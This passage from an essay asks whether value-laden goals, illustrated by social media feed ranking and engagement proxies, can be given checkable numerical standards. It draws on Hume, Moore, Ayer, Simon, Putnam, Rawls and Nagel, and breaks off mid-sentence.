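# Whether value-laden goals can be given rational, numerically checkable standards

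## What does it mean to check a value-laden goal against a number?

A social media feed is a list of posts put together for one person by a ranking system, which is software that chooses and orders what a user sees. Suppose a user opens an app with a thousand posts waiting and will look at ten before she closes it. The software has to pick those ten and put them in order. A thousand is realistic for Facebook, which has more than a thousand candidate posts for each of more than two billion people, according to *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021). The imaginary user in that account, Juan, has a friend's photo of a cocker spaniel waiting for him, another friend's video of her morning run, an article on the best way to view the Milky Way and four new sourdough recipes.

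In the talk *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2016) contrasted value-laden choices with older uses of computing. Engineers who design a bridge or an aeroplane have laws of nature to guide them and fairly clear benchmarks that people agree on, such as whether the bridge swayed and fell or whether aeroplanes are safer. Nobody has such a benchmark for deciding whom a company should hire, or whether a user should see another baby picture, a sullen note from an acquaintance or an important but difficult piece of news. Tufekci said such questions have "no single right answers".

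The contrast holds, but bridges involve value judgements too, such as how much risk to accept and whether the money should have gone to a hospital. People have mostly settled the question of risk before the engineer starts calculating, so it is easy to overlook. Even measuring a person's height requires such decisions. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and that sitting height may be more relevant for a person who uses a wheelchair. The feed differs because people have not agreed on the judgements it involves, but this does not prove that no defensible standard exists. The operator also cannot wait for agreement, because even a feed that follows no principle puts some post at the top.

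### From a goal to a number

A value judgement is a claim that something is good, bad, right, wrong or worth having. "The article was worth four minutes of her time" is a value judgement, whereas "She spent four minutes on the article" is a factual claim. A goal is value-laden if stating it fully requires a value judgement, such as "show each user the ten posts that will do her the most good".

Suppose the operator settles for a narrower goal, that the feed be informative. "Informative" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, even though it looks more factual than "good". A post giving the number of bricks in a stranger's garden wall adds to what the user knows, but hardly anyone would call it informative, because the number is not worth knowing.

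To check the feed, the operator needs a standard, which is a stated criterion and a way of telling whether, or how far, the feed meets it. For example, the standard could be that trained raters judge at least four of the ten posts informative. Here the raters' verdict stands for informativeness. Choosing an observable quantity or procedure to stand for a concept in this way is called operationalisation. But raters cost money and cannot read everything, so the operator will probably use a proxy, an observable quantity that takes the place of the thing that matters, such as how many users click on a post or how long they stay with it.

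Most proxies in recommender systems are forms of engagement, the behaviour that a platform records as people use it, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or other stakeholders (anyone else whose interests the design affects). A correlation with value is not value itself, so a click that is valuable to the platform may be worth nothing to the person who made it.

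Reliability is one of two properties that distinguish a better measure from a worse one. It is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. If one rater finds a post informative and another finds it empty, or if the same rater later changes her mind, the measure is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach retell an extreme case from outside social media. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience a score of 6 out of 100, and a year later gave him a 96. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

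Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Raters who always prefer the longer post would agree with one another perfectly, but their scores would measure length. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree and that people have to support it with reasoning. They show how a precise measure can go wrong using American health programmes that sought the patients with the greatest care needs. Many of the programmes' models used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Insurers and hospitals can record costs to the cent, but costs reflect a patient's access to care as well as her health, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs. In one model that researchers examined, only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black.

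### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a feed works tend to run three questions together:

- Does the feed meet the stated criterion?
- Does the criterion capture the goal?
- Is the goal worth having?

YouTube's switch from views to watch time shows that counting something accurately is different from choosing the right thing to count. Until 2012, its software suggested videos to increase views. In a post explaining the change, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, whether or not anyone stayed to watch. The software now favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on the site. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), daily views fell by about 20 per cent in a single day that March. YouTube reported that time spent watching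 rose immediately. Both counts may have been accurate, but whether the change looked like a success or a failure depended on which one the company used as its criterion.

Whether YouTube meets a target for minutes watched can be checked exactly. In *You know what's cool?* (2017), Goodrow announced that people were watching a billion hours of YouTube a day. Once someone has decided what counts as watching, such as whether to include a muted video in a forgotten browser tab, anyone with access to the company's records can add up the hours and confirm or refute the claim.

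It is much less clear whether minutes watched capture what the company was after. Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, wrote that the milestone "represents the enjoyment" of the videos. Five years earlier YouTube had reasoned that viewers who watch more are happier with what they have found. That empirical hypothesis is plausible up to a point, since a person who abandons a video after ten seconds has probably not enjoyed it. But people also keep watching because the next video starts by itself, or because they cannot sleep. Time spent may reflect satisfaction differently for different people. Stray, Halevy and colleagues observe that if older users read more slowly than younger ones, the time they spend on an item will overstate how satisfied they are. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a metric of "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work.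 It also reported that YouTube relied on such metrics to decide how to pay staff and how to build its recommendation software. Deciding which watch time counts as "quality" requires the kind of judgement that counting minutes had seemed to make unnecessary.

Even if minutes watched tracked enjoyment perfectly, it would still be open whether enjoyment should decide what people see. Tufekci's main example raises this question. In August 2014, protests broke out in Ferguson, Missouri, after a white police officer killed a Black teenager. Her Twitter feed, which no algorithm filtered at the time, was full of the news. Her Facebook feed showed none of it until she switched the ranking off and found that her friends had been discussing it all along. That week, Facebook's ranking instead promoted the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt in which people tipped ice water over themselves. She blames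 ranking by likes, shares and comments, because few people will press "like" on a story such as Ferguson. This is thin evidence about Facebook, since it consists of one person's feed and her statement that she looked into the matter and found the problem widespread, but it is enough for an illustration. A defender of the ranking could show that users enjoyed the Ice Bucket Challenge more, and Tufekci could accept every figure and still object, because her complaint is that the protests mattered whether or not people enjoyed reading about them.

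Engineers face this last question in practice. Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe how a company might make a news feed more politically diverse, and their final step is to keep monitoring whether the goal "is still worthy of being achieved". They suggest surveys and ethnographic research for this. Researchers can use those methods to learn what happens to people who see more diverse news, and what "more tolerant" means to them, but somebody then has to judge whether that outcome is good.

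### How platforms built values into ranking

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) reviews the cases, up to about 2021, where large platforms changed their ranking to serve some value. It found that designers followed much the same three steps each time. They named a concept, chose a metric for it, and adjusted the ranking to raise or lower the metric.

Clickbait was among the earliest cases. Software that ranked items by expected clicks rewarded sensational titles, which designers came to see as a fault and named clickbait. They first tried to measure it with simple quantities, such as the time a reader spent on a page before coming back, or the ratio of clicks to shares. These worked poorly even for such an uncontroversial concept, so most large platforms moved to classifiers, programs that learn to recognise clickbait from examples people have labelled by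 hand. Designers could then train the ranking software partly to reduce clickbait, prefer product changes that lowered it, or push individual items down the list.

A value judgement enters at each step. Calling clickbait a problem means judging that a click won by a misleading title is worth less than other clicks. Some problems are never named, and Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that designers deal with the problems they can see, which favours their own moral views and whatever troubles them and their social circles.

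Choosing a metric for a value-laden goal involves a value judgement. Spotify counted a playlist as fair if it contained songs by artists at different levels of popularity. Anyone can check a playlist against that definition, but using popularity reflects a judgement about what fairness in music means, since a playlist could pass even if every artist on it were a man or came from the same country. Twitter's goal of "healthy conversation" was harder to measure. One version of its metric divided the idea into shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity, and a prototype used models trained on human labels. Whoever wrote the labelling instructions had to decide what counts as receptive, including whether an angry reply to an injustice does.

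Adjusting a system towards a number requires judging how much of one good to give up for another. If a more diverse feed is less engaging, people inside the company have to negotiate over whether the gain in diversity justifies the loss in engagement, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook added "meaningful social interactions" to its ranking as a proxy for well-being, a change that reached an enormous number of people. When Stray, Vendrov and colleagues wrote, nobody had published any information on how the change affected those people's well-being, so the public could not tell whether the proxy had served its purpose.

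The social network X still ranks posts by predicted behaviour. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the ranking code X released in January 2026 estimates the probability of 15 different user actions for each candidate post, from liking and replying to blocking and reporting the author, and combines these probabilities using weights.

### What it means to smuggle in a value judgement

A value judgement is smuggled in when it shapes the result and nobody has stated or defended it. This can happen without bad faith, for example through a default setting that no one thought about.

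Weights are a likely hiding place. Lada and colleagues remark that Juan might be more likely to "like" the running video and more likely to comment on the Milky Way article. To put figures on this, which are invented here, let the chance of a like be 30 per cent for the video and 10 per cent for the article, and the chance of a comment 2 per cent and 8 per cent. Suppose the software ranks by

score = P(like) + w × P(comment)

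where w is the number of likes that one comment is worth. The video scores 0.30 + 0.02w and the article 0.10 + 0.08w, so the article comes first once w exceeds about 3.3. An engineer who sets w at 3 and a colleague who sets it at 4 will give Juan different feeds from identical data. No fact about Juan's clicking habits settles which of them is right, because w expresses a view about what is worth more to him. Facebook's stated answer was to survey users on which posts and interactions they found meaningful or worth their time, and to let the replies guide how the predictions were combined. That, too, rests on a judgement, namely that what people report in a survey is a good guide to what benefits them. But the company put it in writing, and a critic can take issue with it.

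YouTube's 2012 explanation is a mixed case. The company openly stated its new criterion and its inference that people who watched more were happier. In the same short post, it also hoped to become the most important medium in more people's lives, and noted that longer viewing opened up more revenue for its partners. Happier viewers, a bigger place in their lives and more revenue are separate goals that can conflict. As long as YouTube used one number for all three, nobody had to write down which should take priority.

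Jacobs and Wallach see the same thing in disputes over algorithmic fairness, where people who disagree about what fairness is argue over formulas. They want debates about values to happen openly "instead of being couched indirectly in mathematics", where the people a system affects can hardly follow them. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, goes further and treats choices of measure as decisions about how to govern people, made in a process that is "almost always obscured". "Almost always" is a strong claim to support with examples rather than a count, and Spotify's definition and Facebook's surveys show that companies do sometimes publish the judgement.

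An instruction that mentions no values can still produce a result that favors some over others. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* by having three language models rerank YouTube recommendations. They gave each model summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 that YouTube suggested next. One instruction was to rank the videos only by how well they matched the person's recent viewing. The other was to also include a wider range of topics and political views, and to move conspiratorial or extreme political videos down. The first instruction narrowed the range of political views in the ranking, and on two of the three models it moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up for people who had already watched such material. The second cut that exposure substantially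 on all three models, though the list matched the person's viewing somewhat less well.

Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that the wording of an instruction is a value-laden choice rather than a neutral default. Their comparison supports this, because asking only for a good match means deciding that a good match is what counts. The longer instruction is better in that a user could read it and disagree with it. But somebody still has to interpret "extreme", and the two people who labelled videos for the study agreed only moderately on which ones were conspiratorial or extreme (0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Stating a judgement also doesn't defend it, so someone who wants the feed to widen a user's political range should give her a reason why it should.

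## Can facts show that a value judgement is correct?

Suppose the operator of a feed must decide whether to show a user a long article on the flood risk in her district or a video of her cousin's wedding first. The operator knows that the user lives by the river, that she would probably enjoy the video more, and that people who read such articles are more likely to sign up for flood warnings. An engineer concludes that she should see the article first, and a colleague asks him to prove it.

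Many philosophers, and some influential social scientists after them, have held that no amount of factual evidence can show that a value judgement is correct. Others reply that these sceptics demand a kind of proof that nobody demands elsewhere, or that facts and values are harder to separate than the sceptics suppose.

### The gap between "is" and "ought"

David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals start with claims about what is the case and then slip, without notice, into claims about what ought to be. An "ought" expresses something new, he wrote, so they owe their readers an explanation of how it can follow from claims that do not contain it. The engineer's reasoning has the same gap:

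1. The user lives in a district that may flood.
2. The article would help her prepare.
3. So the feed should show her the article first.

The colleague could accept the first two claims and reject the third without contradicting himself. He might think that a feed is for entertainment and that flood warnings are the council's job. The engineer can make the argument valid by adding the premise that a feed should put information about serious danger above entertainment. But this is another "ought", and the colleague can ask what supports it. If the engineer answers with figures on drownings, the argument will again need a value judgement to get from those facts to the "ought".

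Hume also thought that value judgements come from feeling. He asked readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact they call vice. They would find motives, passions and actions, he argued, but no vice until they looked inside themselves and found a feeling of disapproval. A person can accept Hume's logical point without accepting this account, because there could be facts about right and wrong that do not follow from other kinds of fact.

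In a 1964 paper, John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from facts alone. If Jones says to Smith "I promise to pay you five dollars", then Jones has made a promise, which puts him under an obligation, so he ought to pay. By the same reasoning, a company that promised its users a feed in order of date ought to provide one. Critics answered that the argument relies on the judgement that people ought to keep their promises, which is easy to miss because almost everyone shares it. Even if Searle was right, his method covers only what people have promised, so it can't show that this user ought to get an article about floods, which nobody promised them.

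### Why a definition does not close the gap

The operator could try to avoid the problem with a definition. If "a good post" simply means "a post that holds users' attention for longest", then a count of minutes shows which posts are good. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the best-known argument against definitions of this kind, the open-question argument. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some other description, such as "what we desire to desire" (Moore's example) or "what holds attention for longest".
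2. Then the question "This post held her attention for longest, but was it good?" should be as pointless as "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
3. The question is not pointless. People who understand every word of it can still wonder about the answer.
4. So "good" does not mean "what holds attention for longest".
5. The same thing happens with any other description, so no definition of this kind will succeed.

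Moore concluded that goodness, like yellow, is a simple property that nobody can define by listing its parts. He called the mistake of equating it with some other property the naturalistic fallacy. He accepted that all good things might share another property, just as all yellow things send out light of a certain kind, and he thought that finding such properties was one of the aims of ethics. But he held that a person who found one would learn which things are good without learning what "good" means.

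Moore also pointed out that if two sides are only defining a word, they have nothing to argue about. Suppose one team at a company defines "quality" as watch time and another defines it as a high score in user surveys. Each is right about its own usage. But the teams think they disagree, because they want the feed to favour different posts. So "quality" must mean something to them that neither definition captures.

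The last step of Moore's argument is the weakest, because he generalised from a handful of definitions to all of them. Someone can also use a word correctly without knowing its correct definition. A child who can pick out circles, for example, may still wonder whether every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. The argument therefore works well against a short definition such as watch time, but less well against a long, careful one that nobody could judge immediately.

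A. J. Ayer used the same kind of argument in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) but drew a more radical conclusion. He agreed that "right" does not mean "generally approved" or "productive of the greatest happiness", because a person can say without contradiction that a generally approved action is wrong. But he rejected Moore's indefinable property, because no observation can decide between two people whose intuitions about what is good conflict. As a verificationist, he held that a statement has factual meaning only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* traces the step from Moore to Ayer: if "good" has no empirical equivalent, it cannot help to make a statement testable, so a verificationist has to conclude that it adds no factual meaning.

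On Ayer's view, now called emotivism, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole the money. The word "wrongly" expresses a feeling, as a tone of horror would, and may stir the same feeling in the listener. On this view, the engineer who says that the user should see the flood article is also expressing support for showing it and urging his colleague to agree. His only claims that can be true or false are about the river and the article, so there is nothing else to check.

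Ayer still thought moral argument could be useful. If the colleague already disapproves of misleading headlines, the engineer can show him that a particular headline is misleading, which is a question of fact. But Ayer thought that people who disagree about the principle itself have no arguments left and turn to abuse. He also accepted that people could invent a language in which ethical words have factual definitions, and that adopting it might even be desirable. A company is therefore free to define "quality" as watch time, but it is then proposing a new use of the word and needs to say why anyone should accept it.

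Critics quickly pointed out that the verification principle fails its own test, since it is neither true by definition nor open to observation. Alexander Miller, in *Emotivism and the Verification Principle* (1998), adds that Ayer wanted to treat ethical statements as significant in some way and much of metaphysics as nonsense, yet his principle denies literal meaning to both. He therefore needs a further criterion to separate them. Verificationism also need not lead to emotivism. Moritz Schlick was the leading figure of the Vienna Circle, from which Ayer took much of his philosophy. In *Problems of Ethics*, published in German in 1930 and in English in 1939, Schlick held that any meaningful ethical question has an answer, which makes ethics a science.

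Peter Geach raised a problem that does not depend on verificationism. Someone who says "If this post is worthless, the feed should not promote it" has not expressed disapproval of the post. Yet if she then learns that the post is worthless, she can validly conclude that the feed should not promote it. This inference is valid only if "worthless" means the same in both places, so the word cannot simply express disapproval. Later expressivists, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, still held that value judgements express attitudes or plans, and developed accounts of how these could figure in reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether those accounts succeed.

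### Dividing a decision into facts and values

The sociologist Max Weber based advice for researchers on the gap between facts and values. In essays of 1904 and 1917, he argued that social science can show which means would achieve an end, what else those means would bring about, and whether two ends conflict, but not which ends people should choose. He called this restraint value freedom. He accepted that researchers have values and thought that these properly guide their choice of what to study. In his view, only a value judgement about the purpose of universities could settle even whether professors should announce their political views in the lecture hall.

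Herbert Simon brought a similar division into the study of organisations. In *Administrative Behavior* (first published in 1947), he starts with a man walking to a mailbox. The man tightens his leg muscles to take a step, takes the step to reach the mailbox, and goes to the mailbox to send a letter. Each action serves a further goal until the chain reaches a final one. Simon calls decisions "value judgments" in so far as they select final goals and "factual judgments" in so far as they carry those goals out. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, quotes another version, which counts every "ought" as a value, however certain, and every "is" as a fact, however conjectural. A wild guess about how many people will read the flood article is therefore a factual element, while the conviction that a feed should not help anyone poison a neighbour is a value element, even if every user shares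 it.

According to Simon, only the factual elements of a decision can be tested. Observation can show that a prediction is wrong, but neither observation nor reasoning can show that a final goal is. An expert can still call a decision correct in the limited sense that it serves the goals somebody has given her.

His main example is a new city street. Engineers can study how smooth and durable each pavement is, what alternative routes would cost, and how each way of raising the money would spread the burden. The city also has to consider speed, safety, property values and the fair division of costs among taxpayers. The final decision depends on how much weight it gives each objective and on how far each plan would achieve it. A ranking score likewise combines a factual element, such as the estimated chance that a user will comment on a post, with a value element, such as the number of likes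 a comment is worth.

Simon knew that in real problems the same goal can be both an end and a means. A police force, for example, may treat catching criminals as an end in itself and also as a means of protecting the public. He also observed that an organisation gives its goals weights even if nobody thinks about what the weights should be. If a recreation department spends most of its budget on athletics for teenage boys, it has given that goal a large weight, even if the administrator never compared it with the others. Similarly, an operator who never decides whether informing users matters more than entertaining them still gives each goal a weight in practice.

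The distinction has political appeal because it lets elected representatives choose the goals and leave the technical questions to specialists. Daniel Little, in *Herbert Simon's Theories of Organizations* (2019), notes that Simon first attributed the distinction to logical positivism, Ayer's movement, and later presented it more generally. The distinction does not depend on positivism, because a person who believes in moral facts can still separate the choice of a goal from the choice of a means. She would, however, reject Simon's further claim that reasoning can never show a final goal to be mistaken.

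Critics in public administration thought that the division between facts and values let value judgements pass as technical ones. In *The Science of Public Administration* (1947), Robert Dahl complained that writers in the field were most concerned with ends when they claimed to be least concerned with them. His example was efficiency. Harvey Walker had defined the aim of administration as getting the greatest benefit the law intends at the least cost in social resources, which Dahl called vague enough to fit almost any interpretation. Someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit or a cost. The political scientist Dwight Waldo clashed with Simon over the division in 1952, in an exchange that Syracuse University's Maxwell School counts among the key events of Waldo's career. Decades later, in *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants*, a self-described polemic, Dubnick (2018) complained that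 the field's theorists had spent half a century defending it against value-neutral positivism.

Values can also affect which factual claims people accept. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a drug may cause heart attacks, fairly weak evidence may be enough to act on. An operator faces the same question when deciding how sure a classifier must be before the feed hides a post as dangerous medical advice. Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. In principle, this keeps facts separate from values. But a ranking system has to either hide the post or show it, so whoever sets the threshold makes the judgement Rudner described.

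### Could goodness be a natural property?

Moral realists hold that some value judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Naturalist realists add that natural facts, such as facts about human needs, make these judgements true, and that these facts can be investigated like any others. Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) and Richard Boyd's "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988) are the standard statements of the position.

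Their answer to Moore is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. In 1700, someone who knew what "water" meant could have wondered whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Chemists had to discover this by investigation, because reflecting on the word could not have told them. An open question therefore shows at most that "good" and "what meets human needs" differ in meaning, and the two could still refer to the same property.

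Railton proposes that what is good for a person depends on what she would want for herself if she had full information and reasoned well, and that what is morally right depends on what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. Boyd compares goodness to health. Nobody can define health exactly, but its parts tend to occur together and support one another, and doctors study it successfully. Boyd thinks goodness is a similar cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, physical well-being and control over one's own life. If he is right, the engineer can gather evidence by checking whether people who see local warnings live more safely and feel more in control, or just become anxious.

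Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a thought experiment about a planet like Earth, whose inhabitants also use the word "good" to praise things and guide their choices. Their use of the word tracks a different natural property from ours. They call an action good when it obeys certain rules, while we call it good when it has good results. If "good" worked like "water", the two populations would be talking about different things and would not disagree. But most people feel that they do disagree about what to do. The argument is close to Moore's point about rival definitions, though it also applies to properties found by investigation. It relies on an intuition about an imaginary case. Realists can reject that intuition, but they then have to explain why the two populations seem to be arguing.

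Gilbert Harman, in *Ethics and Observation* (1977), doubted that moral claims can be tested against the world, as scientific claims can. Suppose a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others. Most people think she should save the five, which seems to confirm the principle that she should save as many lives as possible. But the same people would object if she cut up a healthy visitor to provide organs for five patients. Such cases test the principle against people's moral reactions. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, by contrast, takes it as evidence of a proton because the proton helps to explain what she sees. Harman argued that if a passer-by sees children set fire to a cat and judges it wrong, his upbringing and psychology are enough to explain his judgement, whether or not the act really was wrong.

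Realists reply that goodness and badness do explain things. Railton suggested that a society which neglects the interests of some group tends to produce unrest, so its injustice helps explain the unrest. Similarly, a researcher might find that users left a feed because it was bad for them. Harman's defender will say that they left because it made them anxious and cost them sleep, and that calling the feed bad adds nothing to that explanation. The realist will answer that the feed's being bad for them consisted in the anxiety and lost sleep, just as the heat of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules. A larger study would not settle the dispute, because both sides could accept the same data about the users and still disagree over whether badness is something beyond the anxiety and lost sleep.

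### Descriptions that already evaluate

Hilary Putnam (2004) questioned whether judgements of fact and value are separate, arguing in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that the two are entangled in two ways. Scientists rely on values when they prefer a theory for being simple or coherent, and these preferences help to decide what they count as a fact. Many ordinary words, such as "cruel", also express thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. A historian who calls a king cruel is reporting something her evidence supports and also criticising him.

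Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values is useful for some purposes, but he rejected a strict division in which every statement is one or the other and values cannot be argued about rationally. He thought this division had practical consequences. Lionel Robbins had persuaded many economists that they could not argue rationally about ends. In response, Putnam pointed to the work of Amartya Sen, who showed in detail how to conduct such arguments in welfare economics.

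Defenders of the division between facts and values think they can separate the description in such words from the judgement. R. M. Hare held that "cruel" combines a neutral description, roughly "causes suffering on purpose", with disapproval. But it is hard to find a neutral description that covers the right cases. A dentist may cause pain knowingly without being cruel, and a person can be cruel by staying silent. Putnam thought that nobody could see how to apply "cruel" to new cases without understanding what people who use the word object to. "Informative" raises the same problem, since a neutral substitute such as "contains facts the user did not know" would also cover the number of bricks in a stranger's wall.

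Even if Putnam is right about such words, moral realism could still be false. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, points out that philosophers with different views about values can use thick concepts in science. A realist can read "poverty causes heart disease" literally, as a claim that poverty has the power to make people ill, while a more cautious philosopher can treat the sentence as a convenient way of speaking. The entanglement still causes trouble for Simon's division of labour, because a manager who sets "informative" as the goal leaves part of the value judgement to whoever decides which posts are informative.

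### Support without proof

Hume's gap is only about logical entailment. Elizabeth Anderson pointed out in "Uses of Value Judgments in Science" (2004) that scientific theories go beyond their evidence too. No set of measurements entails a theory of gravity or of inflation, and several theories can always fit the same data, yet evidence can still support a scientific theory. So the lack of entailment does not show that evidence cannot support a value judgement.

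Anderson also suggested that when people work for years towards something and find it hollow once they get it, they have evidence against its having been worth pursuing. She objected to dogmatism in research, which means holding a value judgement in a way that no experience could count against. Her main example was research on divorce. One approach treated divorce as a trauma and looked for the damage. Abigail Stewart and her colleagues treated it as a change to which families adapt, and asked about gains as well as losses. Their starting point also reflected values, but it allowed them to find either good or bad results.

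The engineer could treat his own view in the same way. If he thinks local warnings deserve the top place, he can say in advance what would make him doubt it, such as users becoming anxious without preparing for anything, or learning to scroll past the first post. If users prepare and later say they are glad they saw the warnings, his view gains some support.

The analogy with science has a limit. A theory of gravity predicts where a planet will be, given some background assumptions. The claim that a post deserves the top place predicts nothing without an assumption about what deserving it involves, for example that users who benefit will be glad afterwards. That assumption contains a value judgement, so the colleague who thinks feeds are for entertainment may accept the results and still reject the claim. Anderson could reply that scientists also need background assumptions, and that people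 can question these one at a time. This seems right, and it is enough to refute the view that facts can never bear on values. But the facts then support a value judgement only if both people accept certain other judgements.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a way of considering value judgements together, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her firm judgements about particular cases and with principles that might explain them. Where the judgements and principles conflict, she may revise either, and she continues until they fit.

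Suppose the operator begins with the principle that a feed should show each user what she will most enjoy. This conflicts with his judgement that the flood article should come before the wedding video. He could give up the judgement, perhaps because the council already sends warnings by text message, or he could add an exception for information that affects a user's safety. Suppose he adds the exception, then thinks of a man whose house flooded last month and who now sees a new article about flooding at the top of his feed every night. The exception covers those articles, but showing them seems cruel. So he narrows the exception to safety information that is new to the user and that she can act on. At each stage he can write down his reason, and a critic can raise another case.

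This method is rational criticism, since it exposes contradictions and special pleading, but it has no unit for measuring how much better one set of principles fits the cases than another. An operator could count the remaining conflicts, but three trivial conflicts may matter less than one serious one, and he would have to judge which are serious. Two careful people may also start from different judgements and reach different conclusions.

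Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium may only make a person's prejudices consistent, since a consistent bigot has reached an equilibrium too. Rawls's defenders answer that a person must also consider rival moral theories and what is known about people and society, which makes consistent bigotry harder to sustain. Virginia Held, in *The Validity of Moral Theories*, agrees that coherence is not enough and thinks people can test moral theories against moral experience, much as scientists test theirs against observation. She expects rival theories to survive such tests, and notes that science has rival theories too.

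### What would count as checking the claim?

How to check the claim "this user should see this post" depends on what kind of claim it is. Relativists and constructivists give different answers from the realists and expressivists already discussed. Relativists hold that a value judgement is correct or incorrect only relative to the standards of some person or group. Constructivists hold that it is correct if it follows from principles that people would accept under suitable conditions, for instance if they had to agree on rules without knowing whom the rules would favour.

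| View | What would make the claim correct | What would count as checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Seeing the post really is good for her, or for people in general, whatever anyone thinks | Studying what happens to people who see such posts, and whether it meets their needs |
| Expressivism | No separate fact; the speaker is expressing support for showing the post | Checking the facts he relies on, and whether he takes the same attitude in similar cases |
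| Relativism | The post meets the standards of a particular person or group | Finding out what those standards are and comparing the post with them |
| Constructivism | The claim follows from principles people would accept under suitable conditions | Defending the choice of conditions, working out the principles and applying them |

Some expressivists will call a value judgement true, but they mean little more than that they share the attitude it expresses. On all four views, the engineer has good reason to find out what the article would do for the user. The views differ over what is left to decide once he knows.

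An operator who proved that moral realism is true would still have to find a measure of what is good and show that it is valid, because a fact can exist without any way of finding it out. For example, there was an exact number of birds in the air over Europe at noon on 1 January 1900, but nobody will ever know it. Moore was a realist, and the only instrument he offered for detecting goodness was careful reflection. Railton's account refers to what a person would want with full information, but researchers cannot interview a fully informed version of her. Boyd's cluster has no formula for cases in which its parts conflict, such as when a warning makes a user safer but more anxious.

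Even if values are only a matter of attitude, there is still something to measure, because attitudes are facts about people, and researchers survey them all the time. Ayer made this point about an older form of subjectivism, which holds that a person who calls something good is reporting that she approves of it. Her statement would then be true or false, and others could in principle check it. Ayer himself thought that she was expressing her approval, not reporting it, but he could still accept a survey as a good measure of how many people approve.

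Suppose 70 per cent of users in such a survey want flood warnings to appear above family videos. For a relativist who takes the majority view of those users as the standard, this result provides most of what is needed to check the engineer's claim. A realist will treat it as evidence but allow that the users may be mistaken, and Ayer would call it a fact about their feelings. All three could accept the figure and still ask why the survey left out neighbours who do not use the app but would also be safer if more people prepared for a flood.

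## Does stating the standard as an assumption keep the value judgement out?

People who disagree about what a feed should show can still accept the same survey result. This suggests that researchers could stay out of arguments about values by stating the contested standard as an assumption and reporting only what follows from it. Anyone could check the result, and others would decide whether to adopt the standard.

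The distinction behind this idea comes from "The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry", part of *The Structure of Science* (1961) by the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel.

### Appraising and estimating

Nagel thought that people use the term "value judgement" for two different activities. Appraising means approving or disapproving of something in the light of an ideal. Estimating means judging how far a particular case fits a type that people already recognise. (Nagel's own word was "characterizing"; "estimating" is the term that Alexandrova uses when she discusses him.)

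His example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, so it is less able to keep its temperature steady. What counts as normal is somewhat vague, because it varies with the animal's age and the altitude where it lives. A physiologist therefore has to use her judgement to decide whether a given animal is anaemic, and this is estimating. If she adds that anaemia is a bad condition, she is appraising. She can estimate without appraising, but she cannot consistently regret that an animal is anaemic unless she has first judged that it is.

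In the same way, a rater who applies a written definition of "informative" to a post is estimating, even when the case is hard. She could do her job well while believing that feeds should only be fun. The operator is appraising when he says that a feed ought to be informative.

Nagel was answering critics such as Leo Strauss, who had argued that a description of a concentration camp that avoided the word "cruel" would read as bitter satire. Nagel conceded that people who call an act cruel are usually condemning it as well as describing it, and that separating the two is often awkward. But a physicist who calls a pump inefficient also does both. Nagel concluded that the difficulty was practical, and that nobody had shown that a neutral social science was impossible. Putnam's view of thick concepts is an objection to this conclusion, because a researcher who does not see what is wrong with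 cruelty may be unable to pick out the cruel acts.

Alexandrova turns Nagel's distinction into a formula for rewriting scientific claims:

If T is operationalised as O, then C.

Here T is a thick concept, O is the observable quantity or procedure that stands for it, and C is the finding. She applies it to a psychology paper by Gruber and colleagues, who reported that positive emotions can harm problem-solving, social bonds and mental health, and concluded that happiness is not always good for people. The rewritten claim is that if well-being means functioning well in many areas over a whole life, then happiness can interfere with it. A hedonist, who thinks well-being is happiness, has to reject the original conclusion but can accept the rewritten one.

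The operator could report in the same form: "If a post counts as informative when two out of three trained raters mark it as useful to know, then the new ranking shows users more informative posts." His colleague who thinks feeds are for entertainment could check this claim and agree with it.

### Mixed claims and the choice of O

Alexandrova calls the claims that this formula is meant to replace mixed claims. A claim is mixed if it meets two conditions:

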